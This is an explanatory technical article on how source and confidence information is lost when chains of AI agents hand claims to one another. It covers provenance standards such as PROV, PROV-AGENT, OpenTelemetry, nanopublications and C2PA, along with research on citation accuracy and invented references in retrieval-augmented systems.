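# Carrying provenance and confidence metadata through chains of AI agents

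## What is lost when one agent hands a claim to another?

Many AI systems now divide a task among several language models, which pass their results to one another as text. For example, one model reads papers, another condenses the notes, and a third writes the answer. A statement can lose both its source and its caveats along the way. The person who reads the answer then cannot check the statement against its source and has no reason to suspect that it needs checking. To prevent this, engineers and researchers have proposed sending metadata with the text to record where each statement came from and indicate how likely it is to be right.

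### Agents and handoffs

An agent is a large language model (LLM) that carries out a task, often with tools such as a search engine. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". In a common arrangement, one agent, the orchestrator, divides a task among several subagents and assembles the result. A handoff is the point at which one agent's output becomes another agent's input. Handoffs run in both directions, since the orchestrator's written instructions are also an input to the subagents.

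*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that worked through a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Software can recheck every step of a formal proof, no matter which agent wrote it. Most of what agents tell one another, such as what a contract requires or what a clinical trial found, has no such checker, so the next agent has to trust it or go back to the source.

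Agents don't pass on everything they read, mainly because of the limits of the context window, the text a model can take in at once. Its size is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Recall gets worse as the window fills, an effect that Anthropic calls context rot. Anthropic attributes it partly to the design of the models, in which every token can attend to every other, so a text of n tokens has n² pairs. A subagent may therefore work through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. If it reads 40,000 tokens and returns 2,000, the summary is 95% shorter than what it read.

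Cost matters too. A short summary costs the orchestrator little to read, but each subagent fills its own context window, which also costs money. The remaining reason is division of labour. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026), a guide to the company's programming assistant, recommends subagents for independent jobs that can run side by side. It also recommends them for reviews, where the earlier conversation is deliberately left out so that the subagent does not inherit its assumptions.

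The subagent mostly determines what is left out of a handoff. *Context Cartography* (2026) finds that subagents in the systems it examines filter and compress their results automatically, and that users cannot set how much. When one subagent's finding bears on another's work, it has to pass through the orchestrator. After several such handoffs, according to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), "critical details are often lost or summarized away". This is a judgement from practice, not a measured result.

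A hand-off can lose a detail as small as the name of a field. In one case from *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models build AI agents, an orchestrator had a coding subagent build a tool for reviewing contracts. The orchestrator's instructions stated that the contents of an attached file would arrive in a field named "file_data". Its message to the subagent mentioned that there could be files but omitted the field name. The subagent guessed and wrote code that looked for "content", "data" or "b64", so the finished tool never read the contract it was supposed to review. *AppSci-Bench* classes this as a hand-off loss because the orchestrator had the detail but never sent it to the subagent. The benchmark separates such cases from those in which the orchestrator never obtained the detail and those in which the subagent received it but still made the mistake.

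When a sentence loses its source or its "may", it still reads well, and often better than before. The loss is therefore harder to notice than a wrong field name, which causes an error.

Using fewer subagents means fewer handoffs, and in October 2026 Anthropic advised developers that folding subagents back into the main agent can improve quality and cut cost. But a single agent on a long task also fills its context window. A common remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises its own history and continues from the summary alone. This is in effect another handoff, and Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can drop details whose importance becomes clear only later.

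### Drug X through three agents

Suppose a doctor asks a system of three agents whether any drug lowers the relapse rate for a certain illness. The first agent, a reader, searches the literature and finds a table of results from a small trial in paper Y. The second, a summariser, has to fit the reader's forty findings onto one page. The third writes the answer.

| Agent | What it writes | What has gone |
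|---|---|---|
| Reader | "A trial of 60 patients suggests that drug X may lower relapse (paper Y, table 2)." | The size of the effect, the comparison group, the length of the trial |
| Summariser | "A trial suggests that drug X may lower relapse." | The source and the sample size |
| Writer | "Drug X lowers relapse." | The hedges "suggests" and "may", and any mention of a trial |

Information can be lost even when each of these agents is careful. The summariser is short of space, and a bracketed table number looks like the easiest thing to cut. The writer is responding to a doctor's question and gives a plain answer.

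A claim is a single statement that can be true or false and is small enough to check by itself. The reader's sentence contains at least three: that a trial of 60 patients took place, that its results point towards less relapse, and that drug X lowers relapse. Table 2 is enough to settle the first two but not the third, which is about patients who were never in the trial. The writer's sentence keeps only the third claim.

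A hedge is a word or phrase that marks a claim as uncertain, such as "may" or "suggests". A citation, here "(paper Y, table 2)", is a visible pointer from a claim to the source meant to support it. Provenance is broader. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a data model from the web standards consortium, defines it as a record of the people, institutions, things and activities involved in producing, influencing or delivering a piece of data. For a claim passed through a chain of agents, that means a record of where the claim came from and what each agent did to it. A full provenance for the writer's sentence would name paper Y and show that the summariser shortened the reader's version and the writer removed two hedges.

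The missing citation is the most serious loss in the table because it makes all the other omissions permanent, at least for an agent that has only the summary to work from. The reader's sentence already leaves out the size of the effect, but anyone can still look that up in paper Y. Once the summariser has cut the citation, the writer cannot recover the effect size, the 60 patients or anything else about the trial, however careful it is. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how signals of doubt travel through such systems, makes a similar point about human oversight, which cannot restore a signal that disappeared at an earlier interface between two components.

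The writer received the hedges "suggests" and "may" and removed them, but it never received the sample size. Telling the writer to keep every hedge might have preserved those words, but the sample size needed to be protected one handoff earlier. Researchers have measured how often rewriting removes hedges and how often citations go wrong, and the two losses turn out to need separate treatment.

### Truth, support, wording and confidence

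Calling the writer's sentence "less reliable" than the reader's conflates four things: whether drug X actually lowers relapse, whether table 2 supports that claim, how certain the sentence sounds, and how confident the model was when it wrote the sentence. Each can change without the others changing.

Ten years later, a trial of 6,000 patients could settle whether the drug works. If the answer is yes rather than no, the truth of the claim is different, but the wording of the reader's sentence, the figures in table 2, and the model's confidence when it wrote are all the same.

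Support can also fail by itself. Suppose the summariser keeps its citations but mixes up two of its forty entries, so that the sentence about drug X now cites paper Z, a study of another illness. The drug's effectiveness and the wording of the sentence are unchanged, and the model is just as confident because it has not noticed the mistake. If drug X works, the doctor receives a correct answer with a citation that does not support it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance in agent systems, stresses that readers cannot tell from a correct answer alone which evidence supported its claims. It also distinguishes support from influence. A document can shape what an agent does without justifying it, and a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. So even with a complete log of everything the summariser read,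 the doctor would not know which paper, if any, supports the claim.

The wording alone changes if an agent deletes the hedges from the reader's sentence but keeps the citation: "Drug X lowers relapse (paper Y, table 2)." The trial is still the same weak evidence for the drug's effect, and the model could still give the same probability if asked. This case is a little tricky, because the unhedged sentence needs stronger evidence than the hedged one did. A strict checker who compares it with table 2 will rightly object that 60 patients are too few to support it.

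The model's confidence is the hardest of the four to see because it may not show in the text. Suppose the reader works once from a clean copy of paper Y and once from a blurred scan. It assigns a probability of 0.9 to having read the table correctly from the clean copy and 0.55 from the scan, but writes the same sentence both times. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes this situation for an agent that searches the web. Before the handoff, the agent may be unsure whether its query captured the question, whether the results conflict, or whether the answer depends on one weak source. The next component usually receives the query, the results and the answer, while a confidence score or written caution is optional.

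A hedge is also an unreliable sign of the model's confidence. The "may" in the reader's sentence could well come straight from the abstract of paper Y. It would then express the trial researchers' caution, and the model might be entirely sure that it has reported them correctly. To pass on the model's own confidence, an agent needs a confidence estimate, which is a number or label for how likely an output is to be correct.

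Such a number is only useful if the next agent knows what it refers to. The reader could be 0.9 confident that table 2 reports less relapse and 0.6 confident that drug X works. If it sends a bare "0.9" and the writer takes it as the chance that the drug works, the writer has attached the right number to the wrong claim. Xia and colleagues call this object drift, and they argue that failures in passing on uncertainty often start with a mistake about what a number means, before the number itself is wrong. They count handoffs among the places where such failures matter most.

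Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often its claims prove correct, and it determines whether the original number was any good. If a model marks a thousand claims with 0.7 and about seven hundred turn out to be right, it is well calibrated at that level. Nobody can judge this from the claim about drug X alone. One false claim marked 0.7 is not evidence of bad calibration, because about three in ten such claims should be false.

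### Why sources and confidence estimates need each other

A source lets a reader check a claim, and a confidence estimate helps the reader decide which claims to check first. Each is much less useful without the other. Suppose a doctor receives a report with 200 cited claims, 20 of them wrong, and has time to check 40. Checking 40 at random would uncover four errors on average. If the report also gave confidence estimates, and 15 of the wrong claims were among the 40 with the lowest estimates, the doctor could find 15 errors by checking those 40. With the estimates but no citations, the doctor would know which 40 claims to suspect but would have no sources to check them against.

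The estimates in this example only have to rank the doubtful claims below the sound ones, so they need not be well calibrated. If every number were too high by 0.2, the doctor would still start with the same 40. Calibration starts to matter when somebody sets a threshold, for example by letting an orchestrator accept every claim above 0.95 without a check. Xia and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that a signal good enough for deciding where to look may not be good enough for deciding what to do. Hedges in ordinary language can also help users decide where to look. The survey cites evidence that users rely less blindly on a system that expresses uncertainty this way, and verify more of its doubtful answers. A hedge without a source also makes users want to verify the claim, but doesn't show them where to check it.

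Losing the source can also corrupt the confidence estimate. Suppose the orchestrator sends out three readers instead of one. The first finds paper Y, the second a review article that discusses paper Y, and the third a newspaper report about it. All three return the sentence "drug X may lower relapse". In the subagent design that *Context Cartography* examines, such results sit next to each other in the orchestrator's context, and no explicit mechanism merges them or removes duplicates. The three matching results then look like a good reason for the orchestrator to raise its confidence. If each result still carries its provenance, the orchestrator can trace all three to the same 60 patients and count them once.

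## What do provenance standards record, and what do they leave out?

An orchestrator can trace three matching results to the same trial only if each result comes with a record of its origin that software can follow. Most standards for such records are older than agents built on language models. Some describe the history of a whole file, others the calls inside a running program, and a few the origin of a single statement. The difference matters to the doctor who asked about drug X, because a complete history of a report may not show where one of its sentences came from.

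### Entities, activities and agents

PROV is the most general of these standards. W3C published it in 2013 so that different systems could exchange provenance records. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) explains it using the example of a newspaper chart about crime. A blogger suspects an error in the chart and uses the chart's provenance record to find the government dataset it was based on, the company that drew it and the employee who did the work.

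PROV describes such a history in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing whose origin someone wants to record, such as a file, a printed book or an idea. It must have some fixed aspects, so if a web page changes, each version can be a separate entity, and the record can show which version somebody read. An activity, such as editing a file, takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. This meaning is broader than the one used in AI, so the summariser and the company that runs it are both agents.

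Four relations do most of the work:

- *used* links an activity to an entity that it drew on.
- *wasGeneratedBy* links an entity to the activity that produced it.
- *wasDerivedFrom* links an entity to an earlier one that it transforms, updates or builds on.
- *wasAttributedTo* links an entity to an agent responsible for it.

Software can log use and generation by watching what a program reads and writes, but those logs aren't enough to show that an output derives from a particular input. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. The activity of painting used the paint, but the picture does not derive from it. Similarly, an agent may open twelve papers and take its answer from only one. PROV has no rule for deciding such cases, so derivation has to be determined by other means before it is recorded.

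### Drug X as a PROV graph

W3C also designed a notation for human readers, PROV-N. Without the prefixes that names usually carry in a real file, the three-agent example looks like this:

```
entity(paperY)
entity(readerNote)
entity(summaryPage)
entity(answer)

activity(reading)
activity(summarising)
activity(writing)

agent(reader)
agent(summariser)
agent(writer)

used(reading, paperY)
wasGeneratedBy(readerNote, reading)
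wasDerivedFrom(readerNote, paperY)
wasAttributedTo(readerNote, reader)

used(summarising, readerNote)
wasGeneratedBy(summaryPage, summarising)
wasDerivedFrom(summaryPage, readerNote)
wasAttributedTo(summaryPage, summariser)

used(writing, summaryPage)
wasGeneratedBy(answer, writing)
wasDerivedFrom(answer, summaryPage)
wasAttributedTo(answer, writer)
```

Someone who starts at the answer and follows *wasDerivedFrom* reaches the summary page, then the reader's note, then paper Y. This works even though the summariser deleted the citation and the writer never saw it, because the graph is stored separately from the text that the agents rewrite. If a journal retracts paper Y, a hospital can also follow the links in reverse to look for everything derived from it.

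The graph is simpler than the real case. The summariser had to fit forty findings on its page, so a full graph has forty notes feeding into *summaryPage*. The doctor asked about one sentence, but the path back from the answer leads to all forty notes.

A finer graph would solve this if we knew which notes each sentence on the summary page came from. PROV lets developers choose the level of detail, and it has a relation for the members of a collection, so each sentence could be an entity with its own derivation. But the software that runs the summariser only detects that forty notes went in and one page came out, not how each sentence was derived.

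The case of the three readers has a similar problem at the source end of the chain. A log of the agents' work covers only the documents they opened. It can link the third reader's newspaper report to paper Y only if that reader noticed the connection or the newspaper published its own provenance record. PROV has a relation for pointing to a primary source, but W3C concedes that what counts as one can be a matter of interpretation.

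PROV also has no standard way to record lost hedges. It can label a derivation as a quotation or as a revision, which means that the new version contains substantial content from the old one. The writer's "Drug X lowers relapse" would probably count as a revision of the summariser's sentence. But W3C defines no attributes specific to revisions, so an auditor would need both texts and would have to compare them to see that the writer removed "suggests" and "may".

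The standard also has no relations for "supports" and "contradicts", and no field for confidence. Developers can add their own attributes, such as "confidence=0.9", but this risks object drift unless two systems agree on what the number is about.

### PROV-AGENT and the printing workflow

Agent frameworks often log prompts and responses, but usually separately from the rest of a workflow's data. That makes it hard to see what a particular response later affected. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to put both kinds of record in one graph.

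The extension makes an AI agent a subclass of PROV's agent and treats each tool run and model call as an activity. A model call uses a prompt and a description of the model, including its name, provider and settings, and generates a response that the graph attributes to the agent. If a tool relies on a model's response, the graph links the two activities with *wasInformedBy*, PROV's relation for one activity using something that another produced. The same graph records ordinary computing tasks, the machine they ran on and its processor load. Some of the vocabulary comes from the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools and data.

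A developer adds a marker to each tool function and a wrapper around the AI model. The software then records inputs and outputs whenever the code runs. The AI model does not write this record, so it cannot omit or invent entries. The first implementation stores only each agent's name and identifier, although the data model can also hold software versions and other settings.

Souza and colleagues built their test around a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors at the printer collect data on each layer. A simulation on a supercomputer predicts how different control decisions would affect the next layers, and another program scores the options. An agent then asks GPT-4o, running in the cloud, to choose one. That choice becomes part of the input for the next layer. A print can have thousands of layers, so one bad decision could affect many later ones. The test is "cross-facility"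 because the printer, the supercomputer and the model are in different places.

The live link from the sensors to the simulation was still under development. Souza and colleagues therefore demonstrated their queries on a distributed workflow that mimicked the planned one. The stored graph could answer five kinds of question, all of which have a counterpart in the drug X example:

| Question | Answer in the printing workflow | Counterpart for drug X |
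|---|---|---|
| What lies behind this decision? | Scores, simulation results, the previous decision and sensor data, back to the experiment's setup | Every prompt, note and paper upstream of the answer |
| What options and reasons did the agent have at layer 2? | The scores, and the reasons the model gave in its response | The summary page and the writer's response |
| Which prompt and response led to a surprising decision? | The exact text of both | The summariser's prompt, with the citation, and its response, without it |
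| What did this decision influence? | The decisions on later layers | Every answer that used the summary page |
| Where did faulty data start, and how far did it spread? | A search backwards for the cause and forwards for the damage | A misread table, and all the text built on it |

An engineer repairing the drug X pipeline would probably find the prompt and response most useful, because they show at which handoff the citation disappeared. But the search for faulty data begins only after a person or a checker has identified a faulty decision, and the graph alone would not flag "Drug X lowers relapse" as an overstatement.

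Souza and colleagues' test also shows only that their graph supports these queries. They did not measure how often the queries led to the true cause of an error or how much time the queries saved, and they give no figures for the overhead of recording.

### Execution traces in OpenTelemetry

Many software teams already collect a simpler record. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for following a request as it passes through several programs. It records a trace, which consists of spans. Each span stands for one operation and has a start time, an end time, a pointer to the operation that started it and optional attributes, such as the name of a model or the number of tokens. A trace of the doctor's question might look like this, with invented times:

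```
answer question        48 s
  reader               31 s
    search              2 s
    model call         28 s
  summariser            9 s
    model call          8 s
  writer                6 s
    model call          5 s
```

An engineer can see at once that the reader agent is slow. The indentation shows which operation started which, in this case that the orchestrator started all three agents, but not that the reader agent's note became the summariser's input. Developers can add that information by linking spans or storing the message text as attributes. In PROV, it is a basic part of the model, which can state that one activity generated the note and another used it.

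Teams also tend to manage monitoring traces and provenance records differently. A sample of traces kept for a few weeks is enough to find slow or failing services, and engineers often leave out the text of prompts because it is bulky and may contain private data. But a doctor who questions an answer six months later needs the trace of that answer, including the text. A company that already uses OpenTelemetry therefore has much of the machinery for provenance, but may not have kept the necessary records.

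### Nanopublications and DIVE

Nanopublications start from the statement instead of the program. Groth, Gibson and Velterop described the format in *The anatomy of a nanopublication* (2010), with scientific findings in mind. A nanopublication packages one assertion, in machine-readable form, with two sets of information about it. For drug X, the package could contain:

- the assertion: drug X lowers relapse
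- its provenance: derived from table 2 of paper Y, a trial of 60 patients
- its publication details: created by the reader agent, with the date and a licence

Keeping the assertion's provenance separate from the package's details helps show who made a mistake. If the reader misread table 2, the fault lies with the package's creator, not with the researchers who ran the trial. Because the package is small, it also avoids the forty branches of the summary page.

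The assertion above has lost its hedges, though. Formal statements usually consist of a subject, a relation and an object, which suits "drug X – lowers – relapse" better than "a trial suggests that drug X may lower relapse". A careful author can instead assert that the trial reported fewer relapses, or attach a confidence estimate. The format doesn't require either, so a nanopublication can record its source perfectly and still overstate the finding. Somebody also has to translate each sentence into formal terms, which is practical for a database of genes and diseases with a fixed vocabulary but much harder for the free text that agents usually exchange.

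Friedman and colleagues (2020), in *Provenance-based interpretation of multi-agent information analysis*, dealt with confidence more directly by combining PROV with DIVE, their own vocabulary for recording agents' appraisals of information and the evidence links between its parts. Software can then pass confidence along the graph and recalculate it when something changes. It can also test the effect of a source being wrong by rejecting it and checking which conclusions lose their support.

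Such a graph can help an orchestrator avoid counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose the orchestrator starts at even odds on drug X, and each of its three readers reports a finding that would by itself justify a confidence of 0.7, or odds of 7 to 3. If the findings are independent, multiplying the odds (a textbook rule, not necessarily the one in DIVE) gives 343 to 27, or a confidence of about 0.93. If the graph shows that all three come from paper Y, there is only one finding, and the confidence should stay at 0.7.

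Errors in the inputs carry through to the result. If 0.7 was too high for a trial of 60 patients, the mistake spreads through the graph to every conclusion that depends on that value. A missing link between the newspaper report and paper Y would bring back the double counting. DIVE also predates today's agents, and Souza and colleagues list it among earlier extensions of PROV that lack the core concepts of current agent systems and their place in a larger workflow.

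### What a C2PA signature covers

Anyone with write access to a PROV database or a store of traces can usually alter the records. Content Credentials, a standard for images, video, audio and documents developed by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), makes such changes detectable. More than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of the standard by February 2026, according to C2PA (2026).

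The central object is the manifest, a signed set of statements about a file. For example, a program that creates a picture records when it did so and whether it used AI. It also computes a cryptographic hash, a short string that in practice changes if anyone alters the content at all. Then it signs the set with a private key. C2PA calls the statements "assertions" and the signed structure that refers to them a "claim", so a C2PA claim is not a single checkable statement. Anyone who receives the file can recompute the hash, check the signature and look up the signer in a list of trusted signers.

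C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) is a developer guide to using Content Credentials for AI output under the current specification, version 2.4. Every standard manifest must contain exactly one assertion that binds the manifest to the content, normally through a hash. The manifest can be embedded in the content file or stored in a separate file next to it.

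If a file builds on other files, its manifest lists them as ingredients. The list distinguishes an edited file, a file placed inside the new one, and an input to a computation such as a model call. A text prompt can be an ingredient of this last kind. The guide describes such inputs as "contextual provenance rather than compositional derivation". A manifest for the summary page could therefore list all forty notes as inputs without recording that any sentence came from any of them.

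The manifest can identify AI-written text more precisely. In one of the guide's examples, it records that an AI writing assistant generated paragraphs 3 to 5 of the first section of a PDF. With a record like this, the doctor would know which paragraphs a model wrote, but not what they were based on.

Verification is also weaker for ingredients than for the file itself. The manifest usually doesn't include the ingredient's data, so a later recipient cannot recompute its hash. Instead, the program checks the ingredient when adding it and stores the result. In a chain of agents, the doctor would have to trust that the summariser's software checked the reader's note.

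The history can also have gaps. If someone crops a photograph with a program that doesn't support the standard, nothing records the crop. Whoever signs the next manifest, in a program that does support it, implicitly vouches for the crop too. The guide also mentions software that deliberately prunes or summarises a branch of the provenance graph and keeps only a label saying that AI produced the ingredient, so a provenance record can lose detail in the same way as the text it describes.

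Platforms and users can also strip the whole manifest from a file. C2PA acknowledges this and offers watermarks and fingerprints as ways to find a stored copy of the manifest. Without that copy, the recipient can't tell whether the file ever had a manifest. C2PA warns against assuming that a file without a manifest is untrustworthy, since adding provenance is optional.

This kind of loss is probably normal for text that passes between agents. The summariser typically receives the reader's note as words in a prompt, not as a file with a manifest attached. If the summariser changes a single word, the old hash no longer matches. To prevent this loss, the surrounding software would have to create a new manifest at every handoff and list the previous text as an ingredient.

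Suppose it does, and the doctor receives "Drug X lowers relapse" in a PDF with a valid signature from the hospital's system. The signature shows that this system issued exactly these words and that nobody has changed them since. It would be just as valid if the drug did nothing. C2PA itself states that provenance alone cannot show whether content is true or accurate. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, 2026), a short summary of a technical study, calls C2PA a promising idea but advises against relying on it yet for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence.

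### The European duty to mark AI output

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act addresses the narrower question of whether AI produced something at all. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format so that others can detect that AI generated or manipulated it. Systems that only assist with standard editing, or that don't substantially change the input or its meaning, are exempt. Separately, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

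A C2PA manifest has a field that can hold such a mark. The mark would be the same for the reader's careful sentence, the writer's overstatement and a sentence about a trial that never took place. It may prompt the doctor to be careful, but it doesn't help them decide which of the three to believe.

### From the record of a run to the support for a claim

PROV-AGENT and OpenTelemetry mainly record execution provenance, meaning which calls ran, in what order, and with what input and output. The doctor also needs claim-level provenance, a record of which passage a claim is based on and whether the passage supports it.

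Wang and colleagues show how much of the second can be derived from the first. They represent a run as a graph and then extract a smaller graph from it. The smaller graph keeps support, contradiction and the flow of content, but drops links that only show what caused or preceded what. If content could have flowed from a document to a claim, but nobody recorded whether the document supports the claim, the smaller graph contains a "candidate" link, which means only that the document may have contributed to the claim. In the drug X example, an execution log that records the summary page as a single entity yields forty candidates for the writer's sentence.

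To establish whether a candidate passage supports a claim, a person or a model has to read the passage, compare it with the claim and assign a support status. Table 2 would support the claim "a trial of 60 patients suggests that drug X may lower relapse". A strict checker would not mark "drug X lowers relapse" as supported, even though that sentence also derives from the table. Wang and colleagues call derivation without support an attributable hallucination. A log that records only derivation would show a complete path from the sentence back to paper Y, but not that the sentence lacks support.

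The smaller graph cannot replace the larger one either, because different runs can produce the same support links. An auditor who knows only that table 2 fails to support the answer can't tell whether the summariser or the writer removed the hedges.

Few researchers have tested the two together. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works, 26 of them benchmarks or datasets, and found that no benchmark evaluates the complete chain of provenance and that few works report traces protected against tampering. They gathered the works by following citations from fifteen starting works, so they may have missed some, and they present the collection as a curated selection.

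Even a graph with a link for every claim also needs to record how each link was made. Software may have logged it, the model may have declared it while writing, or a checker may have inferred it afterwards by comparing texts. In PROV-N, all three produce the same line, *wasDerivedFrom(answer, table2)*. PROV can distinguish them by using bundles, which are named sets of provenance statements that have their own provenance. A record could then attribute one bundle to the logging software and another to the summariser. If the summariser mixed up papers Y and Z on its page, the links it declared would probably contain the same mistake, so the doctor would have good reason to trust the log more.

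## Do citations in retrieval-augmented systems show what a claim rests on?

The citation is often the only part of a claim's provenance that people see. A doctor who finds "(paper Y, table 2)" after a sentence will assume that the sentence came from that table. But the reader agent generated the citation along with the rest of the sentence, so the citation is not independent evidence of where the sentence came from. It may name the wrong source even if paper Y is real and agrees with the sentence.

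Cited answers usually come from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search component, the retriever, finds the passages in a document collection that best match the question. The language model then receives the question and these passages and writes an answer from them. Many experiments use five passages of about 100 words each.

The model can also draw on what it learned in training, which researchers call its parametric memory. If its training data included an article about drug X, it could answer the doctor without using any of the five passages, and the answer might look the same.

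### Three ways to attach a citation

The simplest method is to number the passages and ask the model to write a marker such as "[2]" after each sentence. This takes only one pass. But the model generates the marker like any other text, so the marker doesn't guarantee that the sentence came from passage 2.

A system can also write the answer first and then match each sentence to a source in a second pass. This pass can add citations that the model left out, but it looks for passages that resemble the sentence, whether or not the model used them to write it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, therefore regard such citations as unfaithful by design. If the writer agent has already turned a cautious finding into "Drug X lowers relapse", a second pass could easily attach paper Y to the overstatement.

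In the third method, software creates the pointer. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions Anthropic's Citations API as an example. The API returns structured references to exact characters in a source document. Someone checking a claim can go straight to the cited line, but still has to judge whether it supports the claim. The pointer also leads only to text that the system supplied. If the summariser received the reader's note and not paper Y, even an exact pointer would lead to the note.

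Whether in-line markers or a second pass work better depends on the task. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods of each kind, nearly all using the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. On one set of general questions, the most elaborate second-pass method found 75% of the expected citations, against 37% for its in-line counterpart. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the in-line method scored 94% for correctness but found only 27% of the expected citations, while the second pass scored 75% for correctness and found 74% of them. It is hard to see how a method could reach 94% and 27% at once under the paper's definitions, so I would put little weight on the exact size of that difference.

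### Citation recall and citation precision

To compare such methods, researchers needed a test of whether a source supports a sentence. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed one called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A judge decides whether it is reasonable to say "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement.

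Under AIS, a statement must first make sense by itself. "He was 25 years old" fails until the judge knows who "he" is and when he was 25, so the judge uses the earlier conversation to fill in the missing parts. By design, AIS does not test whether the source is right, so a sentence can pass by repeating a false statement.

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) built two measures on this test. Citation recall is the share of sentences needing a citation that are fully supported by the sources they cite. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. They treat every sentence about the outside world, even an obvious one, as needing a citation.

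Suppose the doctor receives four sentences. Source 1 is paper Y, source 2 is a safety report on the same trial, and source 3 is a study of another illness.

| Sentence | Citations | Support |
|---|---|---|
| "A trial compared drug X with a placebo in 60 patients." | [1][3] | Source 1 supports all of it, source 3 none |
| "Fewer patients relapsed on drug X, and some had headaches." | [1][2] | Source 1 supports the first half, source 2 the second |
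| "Drug X lowers relapse." | [1] | The trial is too small to establish this |
| "Doctors usually prescribe it for six months." | None | None |

The citations fully support two of the four sentences, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations count as correct, so precision is 60%. Both citations after the sentence about headaches count as correct because each supports half of the sentence and together they support all of it.

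Each measure is easy to game on its own. A system that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision. If the answer in the table kept only the first sentence's citation of paper Y, precision would rise to 100% and recall would fall to 25%.

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had people apply these measures to four commercial search engines that write answers. Average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but later tests still use both measures.

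In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) replaced slow, expensive human judges with a model trained for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. Their benchmark, ALCE, joins all the passages cited for a sentence and uses the NLI model to test whether the sentence follows from them. To measure precision, it also tests whether the sentence still follows when each citation is removed in turn.

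On ALCE's questions about short facts, ChatGPT reached a recall of 73.6% with in-line markers, but only 26.7% when it answered without any passages and a second pass added the citations. The second pass did much worse here than in Saxena and colleagues' study, probably in part because the answers came from memory and the matching was very simple.

In a test that resembles a handoff, Gao and colleagues also replaced five full passages with ten summaries, each about a sixth of the original length. The answers contained slightly more of the correct facts, but citation recall fell from 73.6% to 68.9% and precision from 72.5% to 61.8%. When the model could open the full text of a passage before citing it, recall returned to 73.4%, but precision rose only to 66.5%. The number of passages changed along with their length, so the summaries may not explain the whole drop. Still, the result is a reason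 to give readers of summaries access to the originals.

### Three ways a citation can fail

A citation does not always show what a claim rests on. Sometimes the cited source does not exist, for example because the model made up a web address. Sometimes it exists but does not support the claim, as when the model cites table 2 for "Drug X lowers relapse" and the table does not show that. Sometimes it supports the claim, but the model took the claim from somewhere else.

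Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful only if the source also influenced the statement. In their example, a model is asked "What is the capital of Germany?" and given a retrieved document that names Berlin. The model may write "Berlin [1]" because it used the document or because it already knew the answer. The citation is correct either way, but it is faithful only if the model used the document. Citation recall and precision cannot distinguish these two cases.

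### Sources that do not exist

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured how often models cite web addresses that probably never existed. It counted an address as invented if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy. Across ten models and agents answering research questions, 3–13% of the cited addresses were invented. In total, 5–18% did not open, including addresses of pages that had once existed.

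Two of the ten were "deep research" agents, which search in many steps and write long reports. Together they invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary web search. The rate was much higher for Google's agent (13.3%) than for OpenAI's (3.5%). Results also varied by subject in a separate test on expert questions, where 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links in health and medicine did not open, compared with 4.0% in mathematics.

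The archive is incomplete, so a few pages counted as invented may have been real. The count also leaves out references without a link, such as a made-up paper cited by title alone.

Dead links are at least easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests addresses and let them correct their answers. The share of addresses the tool found dead fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10–20%, often because of paywalls or sites that block software, but most of those sampled were real pages. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged.

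### Sources that do not support the claim

A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't contain the claim. *Cited but Not Verified*, published in May 2026, measured this for 14 models. Each model worked as a research agent with web search and wrote cited reports in answer to questions from a set of 130. A program extracted every pair of sentence and citation and fetched the cited page. It then scored each pair on three measures:

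- *Link Works*: whether the page opens.
- *Relevant Content*: whether the page is about the same topic as the sentence, according to a judge model.
- *Fact Check*: whether the page supports the specific facts in the sentence, again according to a judge model.

Despite its name, Fact Check measures support by the cited page, not truth. A true sentence fails if the page doesn't mention it.

Twelve of the 14 models scored above 94% on Link Works, and the 11 commercial models all scored above 80% on Relevant Content. Those 11 scored between 39% and 77% on Fact Check, while the three open models scored between 24% and 51%. The open models also often failed to produce a cited report.

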